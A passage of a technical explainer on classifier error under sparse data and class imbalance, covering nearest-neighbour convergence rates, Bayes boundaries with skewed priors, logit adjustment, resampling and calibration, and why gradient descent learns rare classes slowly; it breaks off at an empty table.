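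A region with fewer examples can have lower error if its data vary in fewer ways. If all constants are set to one, the squared error is about 0.1 in a region with 100 examples and local dimension 2, and about 0.22 in a region with 10,000 examples and local dimension 10.

### When sparse regions dominate the average error

Sparse regions have higher error but receive fewer test inputs. Multiplying the local rate by the density gives a contribution to the average error, per unit volume, proportional to p(x)^(d/(2b+d)). In two dimensions with b = 1, a point where the density is 100 times lower has ten times the squared error but contributes a tenth as much per unit volume. Sparse regions can therefore dominate the average only if they occupy a large volume, as the tails of a distribution do.

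Cannings, Berrett and Samworth (2017), in *Local Nearest Neighbour Classification with Applications to Semi-Supervised Learning*, worked out when this happens for the 0-1 error. They assume that η is smoother than in the bounds above, with two derivatives near the decision boundary, where η is one half. If the tails are thin enough and d is at least 5, the excess error of the standard rule, which uses the same k everywhere, is approximately

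B₁/k + B₂ (k/n)^(4/d)

Both constants are sums of contributions along the decision boundary. For a point away from the boundary, the right class is also the more likely one at nearly all of its neighbours, so the vote is almost never wrong. With the best k, the excess error falls as n^(−4/(d+4)).

The tails are thin enough if the input's distance from the origin, raised to some power above 4d/(d − 4), has a finite average. In eight dimensions, the power must exceed 8. If the tails are heavier, or if d is 4 or less, errors in the tails may dominate. Cannings and colleagues give a two-dimensional example in which the first coordinate, between 0 and 1, equals η, and the density falls exponentially along the second, so the decision boundary extends into ever sparser regions. The excess error falls no faster than about n^(−1/2), compared with n^(−2/3) for the part within any bounded region.

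Their remedy is to use fewer neighbours where the density is low, with k proportional to (n p(x))^(4/(d+4)). In two dimensions, a point where the density is 100 times lower should use about 1/22 as many neighbours. Using as many neighbours in sparse regions as in dense ones would average out label noise equally well, but the extra neighbours would be too far away. For example, with b = 1, d = 2, L = 1 and 100 examples per unit area, the earlier bound is 0.125 for ten neighbours but exceeds 1 for 100 neighbours, so it no longer limits the error in an estimated probability.

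Choosing k this way restores the n^(−4/(d+4)) rate in every dimension, as long as the average of the distance raised to some power above 4 is finite. Cannings and colleagues estimate the density from unlabelled inputs. Their theorem requires on the order of n³ of these in two dimensions, even for a smooth density. They also prove that no classifier can achieve a substantially better rate, even if it is given the true density, so knowing where the data are sparse doesn't make up for the missing labels.

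Some condition on the tails is unavoidable. *Classification with the Nearest Neighbor Rule in General Finite Dimensional Spaces* (Gadat, Klein and Marteau, 2014) requires that the probability of drawing an input where the density is below ε shrinks to zero at a known rate as ε does. Inputs with a density below 0.0001 make up 0.02% of draws from a standard Laplace distribution, which has exponential tails, and 1.1% of draws from a standard Cauchy distribution, which has much heavier tails.

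Gadat and colleagues prove that without such a condition, for every classification rule and any training set size, there is a distribution on which the rule's excess error stays above a fixed level. In these distributions, η oscillates around one half where the density is close to zero, so the few examples there are of little use for predicting one another's labels. Many guarantees for nearest-neighbour methods leave such regions out. One in *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) covers a "good" region of high probability and allows "potentially disastrous regression error" elsewhere.

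Even well-behaved tails slow learning. Suppose the data has two dimensions, b = 1, and the probability of drawing an input with η within t of one half is proportional to t. If the density never falls below some positive level, the excess error falls as n^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times as much data. With Laplace-like tails, the best possible rate is n^(−2/5), and halving the error takes 5.7 times as much data. For the standard rule, Gadat and colleagues prove a bound of n^(−1/3) in that case, and halving this bound takes eight times as much data. Reducing k in steps as the density falls recovers the best rate, apart from a logarithmic factor.

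They tested this in one-dimensional simulations with five distributions and three sample sizes, estimating the density from data. Varying k lowered the average excess error in all 15 cases, by 6% to 37%. With one Cauchy distribution and 1,000 training examples, it fell from 2.3 to 1.4 percentage points. Gadat and colleagues expect the advantage to become negligible as the dimension grows.

### Sparse regions that are easy to classify

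Low density does little harm if every nearby example has the same label. With only one training example per unit area, the noiseless bound on error probability is below 0.001% for a point two units from the boundary, but 97% for a point 0.1 units away.

Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2014), in *Rates of Convergence for Nearest Neighbor Classification*, make the link between density and error precise for noisy labels. Let η(x) be the probability that an input x has label 1. With n training examples, the k nearest neighbours of x lie roughly within a ball that holds a share k/n of the probability. The point x belongs to the "effective boundary" unless the average of η, over this ball and every smaller one around x, is on the same side of one half as η(x) by a margin of about 1/√k. Apart from a small term, the share of inputs on which the k-nearest-neighbour rule disagrees with the best possible classifier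 is at most the probability of the effective boundary. In a sparse region the balls are larger, so the effective boundary is wider, but a sparse region with a single label can lie entirely outside it.

Neural networks can also do well in sparse regions. *Assessing Deep Neural Networks as Probability Estimators* (2021) examined networks that estimate class probabilities for two clusters of points on a line. In one configuration, the large errors occurred below −10, where training data were scarce. In another, the error stayed low everywhere, even below −20 and above 20, where the data were just as scarce. The paper concludes that low density is necessary but not sufficient for large errors. The second configuration shows that it is not sufficient, but the evidence that it is necessary is a pattern in one family of simulations.

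A nearest-neighbour classifier can be accurate even when the neighbours are far away. Yang and Zhang (2023), in *Fast and Multiphase Rates for Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, compare how often the right label and its rival occur in the ball that holds the k nearest neighbours. If the right label is clearly more common, the vote is usually correct, however large the ball. They apply this to inputs with d independent Gaussian coordinates, where the probability of each label depends on a weighted sum of the coordinates. When d is large enough relative to log n, where n is the number of training examples, the classifier's excess error is at most proportional to d/n, even though k is a fixed fraction of the training set. Bounds based only on local smoothness would require a number of examples exponential in d.

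The fast phase does not always last. When Yang and Zhang spread two of the coordinates evenly over a rectangle and changed the labelling, the error fell quickly at first and then much more slowly. At some points in this problem, the right label is the majority only among very close neighbours, so a vote among more distant ones gives the wrong label. Yang and Zhang saw a similar slowdown on real images, where the error on Fashion-MNIST clothing initially fell as fast as on handwritten digits but later fell more slowly.

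### Density depends on the representation

Density depends on the coordinates used to describe the inputs. If each input is a single number, for example, replacing it with the share of all inputs below it makes the density uniform, so no region is sparse. But the examples stay in the same order, and the classification problem is no easier.

Rescaling the inputs to even out the density makes the target, η, change faster in the region that was sparse, so the difficulty remains. Suppose that one region has 100 training examples per unit and another has one per unit, and that η changes by 0.1 per unit in both. Neighbouring examples are about 0.01 units apart in the dense region and one unit apart in the sparse one, so η changes by about 0.001 between neighbours in the dense region and 0.1 in the sparse one. Stretching the dense region tenfold and compressing the sparse one tenfold gives both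 ten examples per unit, but η then changes by 0.01 per unit in the formerly dense region and by 1 per unit in the formerly sparse one. The changes between neighbours are still about 0.001 and 0.1.

Chaudhuri and Dasgupta measure how much η, the probability of a label given the input, changes per unit of probability rather than per unit of distance, because changing the coordinates leaves the probability of a region unchanged. The effect of low density in a given set of coordinates therefore depends on how fast the labels change in those coordinates.

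When inputs have more than one coordinate, changing the representation can also change which training example is nearest. A photograph that is isolated in pixel space may have many useful neighbours in a network's feature space, so anyone who attributes an error to low density needs to say which space they mean.

Density estimates derived from trained networks can also be high for a plain image even if the training set contains little like it. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026) examined several kinds of estimate, including those from image-generating models and from the features of other networks, and found that all of them consistently assigned higher density to visually simple images. This pattern persisted after retraining on only the 10% of training images with the lowest estimated density, and even after training on a single such image. The paper does not explain the cause.

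### What carries over to neural networks

A neural network fits one function to all its training data, so examples far from x can improve or worsen its prediction there, and the distance calculations above do not apply directly. Most theory for trained networks bounds the error averaged over all inputs. Banerjee and Sarkar (2026) point out in *Training Neural Networks to be Locally Adaptive* that a network can achieve the best possible average rate while being badly wrong in a small region.

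One hybrid of nearest-neighbour methods and neural networks predicts a number rather than a class. For each test point, it trains a small network on only the k nearest training examples. With a suitable k, the squared error at that point falls as n^(−2b/(2b+d)), up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of training examples, b is the smoothness of the target function and d is the intrinsic dimension of the data. Nearest-neighbour methods have the same exponent. The theorem assumes that the density stays between two positive limits, so density affects only the constants. But the bound on the distance to the k-th neighbour multiplies n by a constant that reflects the lower limit, so reducing that limit weakens the guarantee in the same way as having less data.

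The opening example varies how quickly the target changes while keeping the density of the data constant. It uses 1,000 inputs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and a target that oscillates rapidly near zero and slowly elsewhere. An ordinary network with 16 hidden units smoothed out the rapid oscillations, and most of its error came from inputs below about 0.2. Training on the five nearest examples instead cut the median squared error from 0.023 to 0.003. Sparsity did not cause this gap, so low density is not necessary for large errors, at least when one small network has to fit the whole range.

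Local training did worse on one version of another test by Banerjee and Sarkar, which used 2,000 inputs with 30 coordinates that lay on a three-dimensional surface. In that version, which used the same oscillating function, every local network had a higher median error than every competing method, including the ordinary networks. This may be because the nearest examples were too far away to be much use, while an ordinary network could learn from all 2,000. If so, a network's error in a sparse region may be well below what nearest-neighbour theory predicts.

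Most of the evidence for classifiers is correlational. *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022) found that correctly classified test inputs were closer to the training set than misclassified ones, both in the network's own features and in a separate 16-dimensional latent space, a compressed description of the inputs. Distance was a much more reliable guide than whether the input lay inside the convex hull of the training data, the smallest convex region containing all of it. *Test Sample Accuracy Scales with Training Sample Density in Neural Networks* (2021) divides the input space into regions where the network is linear and derives a bound on training error smoothed across these regions. The bound is inversely proportional to the density of training examples in the network's representation. *A Theoretical-Empirical Approach to Estimating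 Sample Complexity of DNNs* (2021) estimates test error from the gaps between training examples in feature space.

Distance in a classifier's own features is hard to interpret as a cause of error. Training pulls the examples of each class together, so an ambiguous image may end up between two groups because the network cannot classify it, not because similar images were scarce. This objection applies less to the result in the separate latent space. Low density may also slow training in a region, which would produce the same correlation between distance and error.

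Distance may add little information about errors beyond the network's own confidence. In *ShiftGuard* (2026), adding feature distance to confidence did not improve the detection of misclassified images, even though the rank correlation between the two was only about 0.39. *ShiftGuard* suggests, without testing it, that the network is confident mainly about images close to the centre of a class, and that the rest of the variation in distance is mostly noise. This result is consistent with the finding that errors are more common far from the training data, because the network's confidence may already reflect that distance.

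More direct evidence comes from choosing which examples to label. Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, clustered images by features computed without labels, then labelled the image in the densest part of each cluster. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 with ten labelled images and the rest unlabelled reached 93.2% accuracy, an improvement of 39.4% over labelling random images. An example in a dense region is close to many test inputs, so its label is useful more often. Clustering also made the chosen images varied and roughly balanced across classes, so density does not account for the whole gain.

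Typical examples are more valuable when there are few labels, and atypical examples are more valuable when there are many. Hacohen and colleagues illustrate this with two regions that a model learns separately. One holds 80% of the inputs, and its error after m examples from that region is e^(−m). The other holds 20% and needs ten times as many examples to reach the same error. Under random sampling, an extra example from the common region lowers the average error more than one from the rare region until the training set reaches about five examples. After that, an extra example from the rare region lowers it more. With ten training examples in total, the error is 0.03% in the common region and 82% in the rare one.

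## Class priors: a gap that remains with unlimited data

The errors covered so far shrink with more examples. But when classes overlap, even the best possible classifier can have a much higher error on a rare class, because it favours the common class when an input could belong to either.

### Where the best boundary lies

Let π_c be the prior of class c and f_c(x) the density of inputs within that class. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input x belongs to class c is

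P(c | x) = π_c f_c(x) / Σ_k π_k f_k(x)

A classifier that names class c at x is wrong with probability 1 − P(c | x), so it minimizes its average error by naming the most probable class at every x. This is the Bayes classifier. The denominator is the same for every class, so with two classes the Bayes classifier predicts the rare one when

log [f_rare(x) / f_common(x)] ≥ log (π_common / π_rare)

The left side measures how strongly the input indicates the rare class, and the right side is a fixed threshold. If nine in ten examples belong to the common class, the Bayes classifier predicts the rare class only for inputs that are at least nine times as likely under the rare class as under the common one. If no input meets that condition, it never predicts the rare class.

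Training on cross-entropy leads to the same boundary. The expected loss at a given x is −Σ_c P(c | x) log p̂_c, which is lowest when the predicted probabilities p̂_c equal the true probabilities P(c | x). A large enough network that reached this minimum with unlimited data would favour the common class exactly as the Bayes classifier does.

### A worked example

Suppose that inputs are single numbers. The majority class has a prior of 0.9 and a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1. The minority class has a prior of 0.1 and a normal distribution with mean +1 and the same standard deviation. The log of the ratio of their densities is

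−(x − 1)²/2 + (x + 1)²/2 = 2x

The boundary therefore lies where 2x = log 9, at x ≈ 1.10. This is beyond the minority class's mean, so more than half of that class is misclassified. With equal priors, the boundary would lie at 0, halfway between the means.

| | Boundary at 1.10 | Boundary at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Minority error | 54% | 16% |
| Majority error | 1.8% | 16% |
| Overall error | 7% | 16% |
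| Share of minority predictions that are correct | 74% | 37% |

Out of 1,000 inputs, moving the boundary from 1.10 to 0 finds 38 more minority examples but misclassifies 127 more majority examples.

For two normal distributions with the same spread, Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué give the minority error as

Φ(−Δ/2 + (log ρ)/Δ)

Here Δ is the distance between the means in standard deviations, ρ is the ratio of the priors and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula for the majority error has a minus sign before the second term. In the example, raising ρ from 9 to 99 increases the minority error from 54% to 90%. With ρ back at 9, moving the means six standard deviations apart reduces the minority error to 0.4%, so a skewed prior does little harm when the classes barely overlap.

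Some of their other claims do not hold in this example. They write that the lowest possible overall error rises with imbalance, but here it falls from 16% with equal priors to 7% at nine to one. They also write that the best classifier never predicts the minority once the ratio of priors exceeds a threshold, which is 7.4 for these means. Yet at nine to one the Bayes classifier still recognizes 46% of the minority. Their finite-sample formula multiplies Δ by the square root of the number of examples per feature, so the error would vanish as the data grew, which is impossible for overlapping classes.

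Their experiment shows the expected pattern. They removed examples of one class from a balanced genomic dataset and trained several standard classifiers. Logistic regression and similar models recognized 75% to 80% of that class when the two classes were equally common, but almost none of it when the other class was 20 times as common. The few times they still predicted the minority class, they were more often correct, as in the table above. However, removing examples also leaves fewer to learn from, so the prior may not be the only cause.

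### The gap in cross-entropy

Cross-entropy is also higher on the minority in this example, even when the classifier reports the true probabilities. Taking the negative log of Bayes' rule and averaging over class c gives

L_c = −log π_c − D_c

D_c is the average, over inputs from class c, of log [f_c(x)/f(x)], where f is the density of all inputs. It measures how informative the inputs are about membership of the class. For the minority, −log π_c is 2.30 and D_c is 1.13, so the loss is the difference, 1.17. For the majority, they are 0.105 and 0.032, so the loss is about 0.07. The minority's loss is about 16 times as high, and even with unlimited data, a classifier could lower it only by raising the average loss above 0.18.

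If the densities within each class stay the same, lowering a class's prior lowers its probability at every x, so its error and cross-entropy rise or stay the same. But the rarer of two classes does not always do worse. Suppose 600 of 1,000 inputs are common and 400 are rare, and 100 of the common ones look exactly like the rare ones. The Bayes classifier labels those 100 and all 400 rare inputs as rare, because the rare class outnumbers the common class where the two overlap. It therefore gets every rare input right and a sixth of the common ones wrong.

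### Removing the prior from the logits

Test sets with equal numbers from each class call for a different boundary. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, set out to minimize the balanced error, the plain average of the error rates of the classes. The best rule for this measure treats all priors as equal and picks the class with the largest f_c(x), or equivalently the largest P(c | x)/π_c. If o_c is the network's logit for class c, this means predicting the class with the largest

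o_c − τ log π_c

with τ = 1. This correction is called logit adjustment. In the worked example it raises the minority's logit by log 9, or about 2.2, relative to the majority's, and so moves the boundary from 1.10 to 0. It requires no retraining. Because the probabilities of neural networks are often inaccurate, Menon and colleagues allow other values of τ.

The correction can also go into the training loss. Balanced Softmax, which Ren, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Balanced Meta-Softmax for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition*, derived from Bayes' rule, replaces the usual softmax during training with

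p̂_j = n_j exp(o_j) / Σ_k n_k exp(o_k)

where n_j is the number of training examples in class j. Multiplying by n_j is the same as adding log n_j to the logit. To fit the training data, the logit plus this offset has to match log P(j | x), up to a constant shared by all classes. The logit alone then matches log [P(j | x)/π_j], so at test time the network simply predicts the class with the largest logit. Menon and colleagues proposed the same loss with an adjustable τ.

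With priors of 0.9 and 0.1, the offset means that a minority example needs a margin 2.2 larger than under ordinary cross-entropy to reach the same loss, while a majority example needs one 2.2 smaller. Weighting each example by 1/π_c would lead to the same boundary with unlimited data. But Menon and colleagues point out that weights have little effect when the classes are separable, because a network that already fits every training example has almost no loss to weight.

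They tested the theory on two overlapping normal distributions in two dimensions, with a minority prior of 5%. By the formula above, the ordinary Bayes boundary has a balanced error of 18%, and the lowest possible is 7.9%. A linear classifier trained on 10,000 examples with the adjusted loss came close to 7.9%.

### Measured gains

In Menon and colleagues' experiments, adjusting a trained network's logits with τ = 1 lowered the balanced error from 27.2% to 22.6% on CIFAR-10-LT, a version of the CIFAR-10 photographs with an imbalance ratio of 100. The best value of τ lowered it to 19.1%. Since τ = 1 is optimal when the network's probabilities are correct, this suggests that they were inaccurate. On iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs, τ = 1 lowered the balanced error from 38.7% to 34.0%.

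The gain should grow with the imbalance, and Ren and colleagues found that it did. On CIFAR-10-LT, Balanced Softmax raised accuracy by 0.9 points at an imbalance ratio of 10, 5.7 points at 100 and 7.8 points at 200.

*A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary cross-entropy with Balanced Softmax on several image datasets, averaging three runs of each, and shows which classes benefit. In the table, "Many" classes have more than 100 training images, "Few" have about 20 or fewer, and "Medium" lie between. CIFAR-100-LT has an imbalance ratio of 100. ImageNet-LT contains photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, and Places-LT contains 365 kinds of scene.

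| Dataset | Training loss | Accuracy on Many | Medium | Few | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100-LT | Cross-entropy | 65.9% | 36.2% | 9.9% | 37.3% |
| CIFAR-100-LT | Balanced Softmax | 61.9% | 40.4% | 19.9% | 40.7% |
| ImageNet-LT | Cross-entropy | 68.8% | 47.0% | 22.4% | 46.0% |
| ImageNet-LT | Balanced Softmax | 63.6% | 51.4% | 38.2% | 51.0% |
| Places-LT | Cross-entropy | 39.2% | 18.5% | 6.6% | 21.4% |
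| Places-LT | Balanced Softmax | 36.8% | 27.5% | 18.6% | 27.6% |

Correcting for the prior cut the gap between Many and Few classes from 56 to 42 points on CIFAR-100-LT, from 46 to 25 on ImageNet-LT and from 33 to 18 on Places-LT. The correction therefore removed between a quarter and just under half of the gap. This is only a rough estimate of the prior's share, because training with a different loss also changes the features the network learns.

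The overall gains depend on test sets in which every class is equally common. Accuracy on the Many classes fell on all three datasets. Most images drawn with the training priors would come from those classes, so overall accuracy on such images could fall too.

### What the correction cannot repair

Logit adjustment cannot separate classes that overlap in the network's features. In the worked example, no boundary has a balanced error below 16%. Moving the boundary reduces errors on one class but increases them on the other. A lower balanced error would require an input that distinguishes the classes better.

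Correcting for the prior also cannot fix a poor estimate of a class. Suppose a classifier has seen so few minority examples that it places their mean at +2 instead of +1. After a perfect correction for the prior, its boundary lies at 0.5, halfway between −1 and +2. The minority error is then 31%, while the majority error is 7%. This gap remains after the effect of the prior is removed because the classifier has the wrong f_c(x).

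Adjusting for class priors requires the network's unadjusted probabilities to match the true ones under the training priors. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) calls this the "calibration assumption." *Prior2Posterior* (2024) argues that a network of limited capacity may not meet it, in which case subtracting the class frequencies gives the wrong correction. The paper's method instead estimates an "effective" prior from the network's own predictions.

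The correction also assumes that each class has the same distribution in training and testing. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) finds that this assumption fails in the feature space of large pretrained networks when all their weights are retrained on long-tailed data. Retraining packs the training examples of a rare class close together, but new examples of that class remain spread out. Larger margins may partly compensate for this overfitting, but subtracting the prior doesn't bring the new examples closer together.

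### When the uncorrected boundary is right

If a classifier will face the same class priors in use as in training, and all errors are equally bad, the uncorrected boundary gives the lowest average error. In the worked example, correcting it would more than double the number of errors. A high error rate on the rare class then results from minimizing the average error, and does not mean that training has failed.

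If the class priors in use, q_c, differ from the training priors, π_c, the classifier should predict the class with the largest o_c − log π_c + log q_c, which moves the boundary. For example, if the minority made up 30% of cases in use instead of 10%, the boundary would lie at 0.42. Balanced Softmax and logit adjustment with τ = 1 are the special case in which all q_c are equal.

Treating one kind of error as worse than the other moves the boundary in the same way. If missing a minority case is C times as bad as a false alarm, the rule with the least expected harm is to predict the minority whenever its probability is at least 1/(1 + C). With C = 9, that threshold is 10%, and the boundary lies at 0. Choosing the balanced boundary for a population with a 10% minority therefore amounts to treating each missed case as nine times as bad as a false alarm. That may be reasonable for cancer screening,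 but it is a judgement about the harm of each error, which we can't make from the class counts alone.

### The case for and against rebalancing the data

Many practitioners change the training data instead of the logits. They duplicate minority examples (oversampling), discard majority examples (undersampling) or use SMOTE, which creates artificial minority examples by interpolating between real ones. In the worked example, undersampling the majority class until both classes are the same size would make each prior one half and move the boundary to 0.

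Rebalancing would also make the classifier poorly calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities would no longer match the actual class frequencies. At x = 0, for example, the rebalanced classifier gives a 50% probability of the minority class, when the true figure is 10%. Its cross-entropy on the minority falls from 1.17 to 0.36, but its average cross-entropy at the real priors rises from 0.18 to 0.36. Applying a 10% threshold to the original probabilities gives the same decisions as applying a 50% threshold after rebalancing, and the original probabilities still show the true risk.

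Results from medicine agree with this calculation. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* found that undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE all made logistic regression models strongly overestimate the probability of the minority class. They did not improve the AUC, the probability that a random minority case scores higher than a random majority case. Shifting the threshold gave a similar balance between errors on the two classes to that from resampling.

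*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh et al., 2026) extended the test to other models, using ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients in total. One model was a neural network that identified diabetes among 253,680 survey respondents, 13.9% of whom had it. Undersampling the respondents without diabetes until the two groups were equal in size lowered the network's AUC from 0.83 to 0.82 and nearly doubled the mean squared error of its predicted probabilities, from 0.098 to 0.183. In theory, training on equal numbers should raise the predicted log odds of diabetes by log(86.1/13.9), or 1.82. The measured calibration intercept, which would be 0 for an unbiased model, was −1.83.

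If undersampling changes only the prior, dividing the predicted odds by the same factor should restore the probabilities. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) found that this correction works for undersampling but not for SMOTE, because SMOTE's artificial examples also change the distribution within the minority class. Similarly, the calibration slope of Andersen and colleagues' diabetes network, ideally 1, was 0.98 after undersampling but 0.62 after SMOTE, which indicates that SMOTE made the predictions too extreme as well as too high.

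Some evidence favours rebalancing. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2019 benchmark by Kovács with 104 datasets and four kinds of classifier, including a neural network. SMOTE raised the average AUC of all four, and that of decision trees rose from 0.812 to 0.881. Shifting a threshold cannot raise AUC, because it leaves the ranking of cases unchanged. But the benchmark included no strong ensemble methods, such as gradient boosting. Intharah and colleagues found no difference in AUC between SMOTE and no resampling in their own tests with random forests and gradient boosting. A tuned threshold also beat SMOTE on the geometric mean of the two classes' accuracies. These comparisons used tabular data, so the results may not carry over to images.

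For image networks, rebalancing from the start of training can give lower accuracy than correcting the logits, even on a balanced test set. On CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance ratio of 200, Ren and colleagues measured 41.0% accuracy with ordinary training, 37.8% with equal class sampling and 45.9% with Balanced Softmax. Applying both methods can overcorrect. In the worked example, equal sampling followed by logit adjustment with the original priors would move the boundary to −1.10, and the majority would then have the 54% error.

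Ren and colleagues still found rebalancing useful under extreme imbalance. In LVIS, an image dataset with an imbalance ratio of 26,148, the class "bait" may appear once for every few thousand times "banana" does, so it has little influence on training even if the loss has the right minimum. They learned weights for the loss during training instead of resampling the images, because one image may contain objects of several classes. Adding this learned reweighting to Balanced Softmax raised the average precision on rare LVIS classes from 16.2 to 19.6 out of 100.

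## Why gradient descent learns rare classes later

A loss function with the right minimum helps a rare class only if training gets close to that minimum. A class like "bait" contributes so few terms to the average loss that gradient descent may need very many steps to fit it, even if all its examples are available from the start. The training hitting time is the number of steps this takes.

### One parameter per class

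Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, illustrate the delay with a toy problem. Class k has prior π_k, a single parameter w_k of its own and a loss of w_k²/2. The average loss is the sum of π_k w_k²/2 over all classes, so its gradient with respect to w_k is π_k w_k. With a step size of s, each step multiplies w_k by 1 − sπ_k, and after t steps

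w_k(t) = (1 − sπ_k)^t w_k(0)

When sπ_k is small, the loss on class k shrinks by a factor of about e^(−2sπ_k t). Cutting it by a factor of F therefore takes about

t ≈ log F / (2sπ_k)

steps, so the training hitting time is inversely proportional to the prior. With priors of 0.99 and 0.01 and a step size of 1, the rare class takes 229 steps to cut its loss 100-fold, while the common class does better than that in one step. A larger step size cannot close the gap. Above 2/π₁, where π₁ is the largest prior, the common class's parameter overshoots by more at every step.

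The time until sampling first draws an example of the rare class also grows as 1/p, but for a different reason. Here gradient descent uses the whole training set, including the rare class, at every step, and it learns that class slowly because the class's gradient is small.

Cross-entropy gives the same result. Suppose there are two classes, all inputs within a class are identical, and the classes share no weights. If the steps are very small, the margin m of class k grows at a rate of 2π_k/(1 + e^m). Starting from zero, it satisfies

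m + e^m = 1 + 2π_k t

The loss depends on the class's prior π_k and the time t only through their product, so a class 100 times rarer takes exactly 100 times as long to reach any given loss. For example, reaching a loss of 0.1 takes 5.4/π_k units of time. Kunstner and colleagues prove that, for any number of classes, the loss eventually falls in proportion to 1/(π_k t).

This delay depends on the examples of a class having something in common. A network normally learns a common class faster because the class's many similar examples push the weights in the same direction. Kunstner and colleagues point out that if all inputs are nearly orthogonal, so that fitting one barely changes the predictions for the others, gradient descent fits every class equally fast. This is because each example counts equally little in the average loss, whatever its class.

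### When learning the common class makes the rare one worse

In the toy problem, the rare class's loss falls slowly but never rises. In a real network, the classes share weights, so a step that helps one can harm another. Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi found in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance* (2023) that performance on the minority class often gets worse at the start of training, an effect they call the minority initial drop.

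To see when it happens, write g_c for the gradient of class c's contribution to the average loss. Gradient descent moves the weights against the sum of the two classes' gradients. A small step of size s changes class c's contribution by about

−s ‖g_c‖² (1 + C cos α)

where α is the angle between the two gradients and C is the length of the other class's gradient divided by the length of g_c. The loss on the class therefore falls only if

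1 + C cos α > 0

Suppose the majority class has 60 times as many examples as the minority, and the average gradient per example is equally long in both classes. The majority's total gradient is then 60 times as long as the minority's, so a small gradient descent step raises the minority's loss whenever the two gradients are more than about 91 degrees apart. The same step lowers the majority's loss at any angle. If the classes were the same size, the step would lower both losses unless the gradients pointed in exactly opposite directions.

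The majority and minority gradients are likely to conflict early in training, because a quick way to lower the average loss is to raise the majority's logit for every input. In the earlier example with priors of 0.99 and 0.01, learning only the class shares raised the minority's loss from 0.69 to 4.61. The minority's loss starts to fall once the majority's loss, and therefore its gradient, is small.

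Francazi and colleagues trained a network by full-batch gradient descent on two classes with an imbalance of 60:1. Within the first pass through the data, the network's accuracy rose to 100% on the majority class and fell to zero on the minority class. They also tried dividing each class's gradient by its length before adding them. This makes C equal to 1, so with small enough steps both losses fall unless the gradients are exactly opposed. The initial drop in minority accuracy disappeared, and after about 200 passes this network had surpassed the best performance that ordinary gradient descent reached in 3,500.

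Part of that advantage on new data may come from the test set, which had the same number of examples from each class. Ordinary gradient descent stops where the two classes' gradients cancel, and the majority's gradient includes more examples. After normalization, training can stop wherever the two gradients point in opposite directions, even if their original lengths differ. The method can therefore shift the decision boundary towards the majority, which improves balanced accuracy even without faster learning.

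The idea goes back to Anand, Mehrotra and colleagues (1993). In *An Improved Algorithm for Neural Network Classification of Imbalanced Training Sets*, they noticed that the minority class's gradient was much shorter than the majority class's, and proposed moving the weights along the line that bisects the angle between the two gradients.

Normalization works less well with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step. At 60:1, a batch of 610 examples contains about 600 from the majority and 10 from the minority. An average over 10 examples is noisier than one over 600, so the minority's estimated gradient often points in the wrong direction, and dividing it by its length does not correct the direction. Francazi and colleagues calculate that the fraction of the normalized step lost to this noise is inversely proportional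 to the number of examples from the class. If the majority loses 0.1% of its step this way, the minority loses 6%.

Their experiments support this explanation. With small batches, the initial drop persisted after normalization, but it disappeared when they also scaled up the minority's gradient to compensate for the calculated loss. Filling every batch with equal numbers from each class prevented the drop in all their experiments, with or without normalization.

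They also stress that the lengths of the gradients matter, not the class counts themselves. The two are closely related at the start of training but less so later. A class that isn't rare can produce the same gradient imbalance if it is hard to learn.

### How long the minority takes to catch up

In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) studied what happens once a network has fitted the majority. They write the average loss as L = L₁ + L₀, where L₁ comes from the majority and L₀ from the minority. At a minimum of L₁, the majority's gradient is zero, so only the minority's gradient still moves the weights. The length of that gradient is at most some number τ, which is small because the minority has few examples.

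Suppose L₁ has a curvature of at least δ in every direction around its minimum. Moving the weights a distance r from that minimum creates an opposing gradient of about δr, which balances the minority's gradient at a distance of about τ/δ. Bachoc and colleagues prove that if τ is small enough, each minimum of L₁ has a matching minimum of L within 4τ/δ. A network that ignores the minority can therefore have nearly the same weights as one that has learned from all the data.

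Covering this short distance can still take a long time. If the curvature of L is at most Λ, then the gradient at distance r from a minimum is at most Λr, so the distance cannot shrink faster than e^(−Λt). Here t is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. Reducing the remaining distance to a fraction ε of its starting value takes at least

t ≥ (1/Λ) log(1/ε)

With Λ = 1 and a step size of 0.01, closing 99% of the distance takes about 460 steps. The bound does not depend on the minority's share, so it alone does not show that rarer classes take longer to catch up. The assumption about curvature also excludes the toy problem above, where the majority's loss is flat along the rare class's own parameter. In that problem, the catch-up time does grow as 1/π_k.

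To measure the catch-up time, Bachoc and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image network with 11 million weights, on a two-class image dataset with about 3% minority examples. They first trained it on the majority's loss alone until it reached a minimum, then on the full loss until it was barely getting closer to the corresponding minimum of that loss. The second stage took an average of 469 passes through the data across 30 runs, but changed the weight vector by only 0.6% of its length.

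That starting point is deliberately unfavourable. In a separate comparison, the network took 600 passes to reach 99% training accuracy on the minority when it started from the majority-only solution, and 140 when it started from ordinary random weights. Overall training accuracy reached 99% after 100 passes, when the minority's loss was still much higher. With a 3% minority, a classifier can be 99% accurate overall while getting a third of the minority wrong.

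Bachoc and colleagues also removed most of the images of one CIFAR-10 class and kept 5,000 in each of the other nine. The table shows how much longer that class took than the whole dataset to reach 90% training accuracy, averaged over three runs.

| Network | Weights | 50 images left | 500 left | 1,500 left | 4,000 left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
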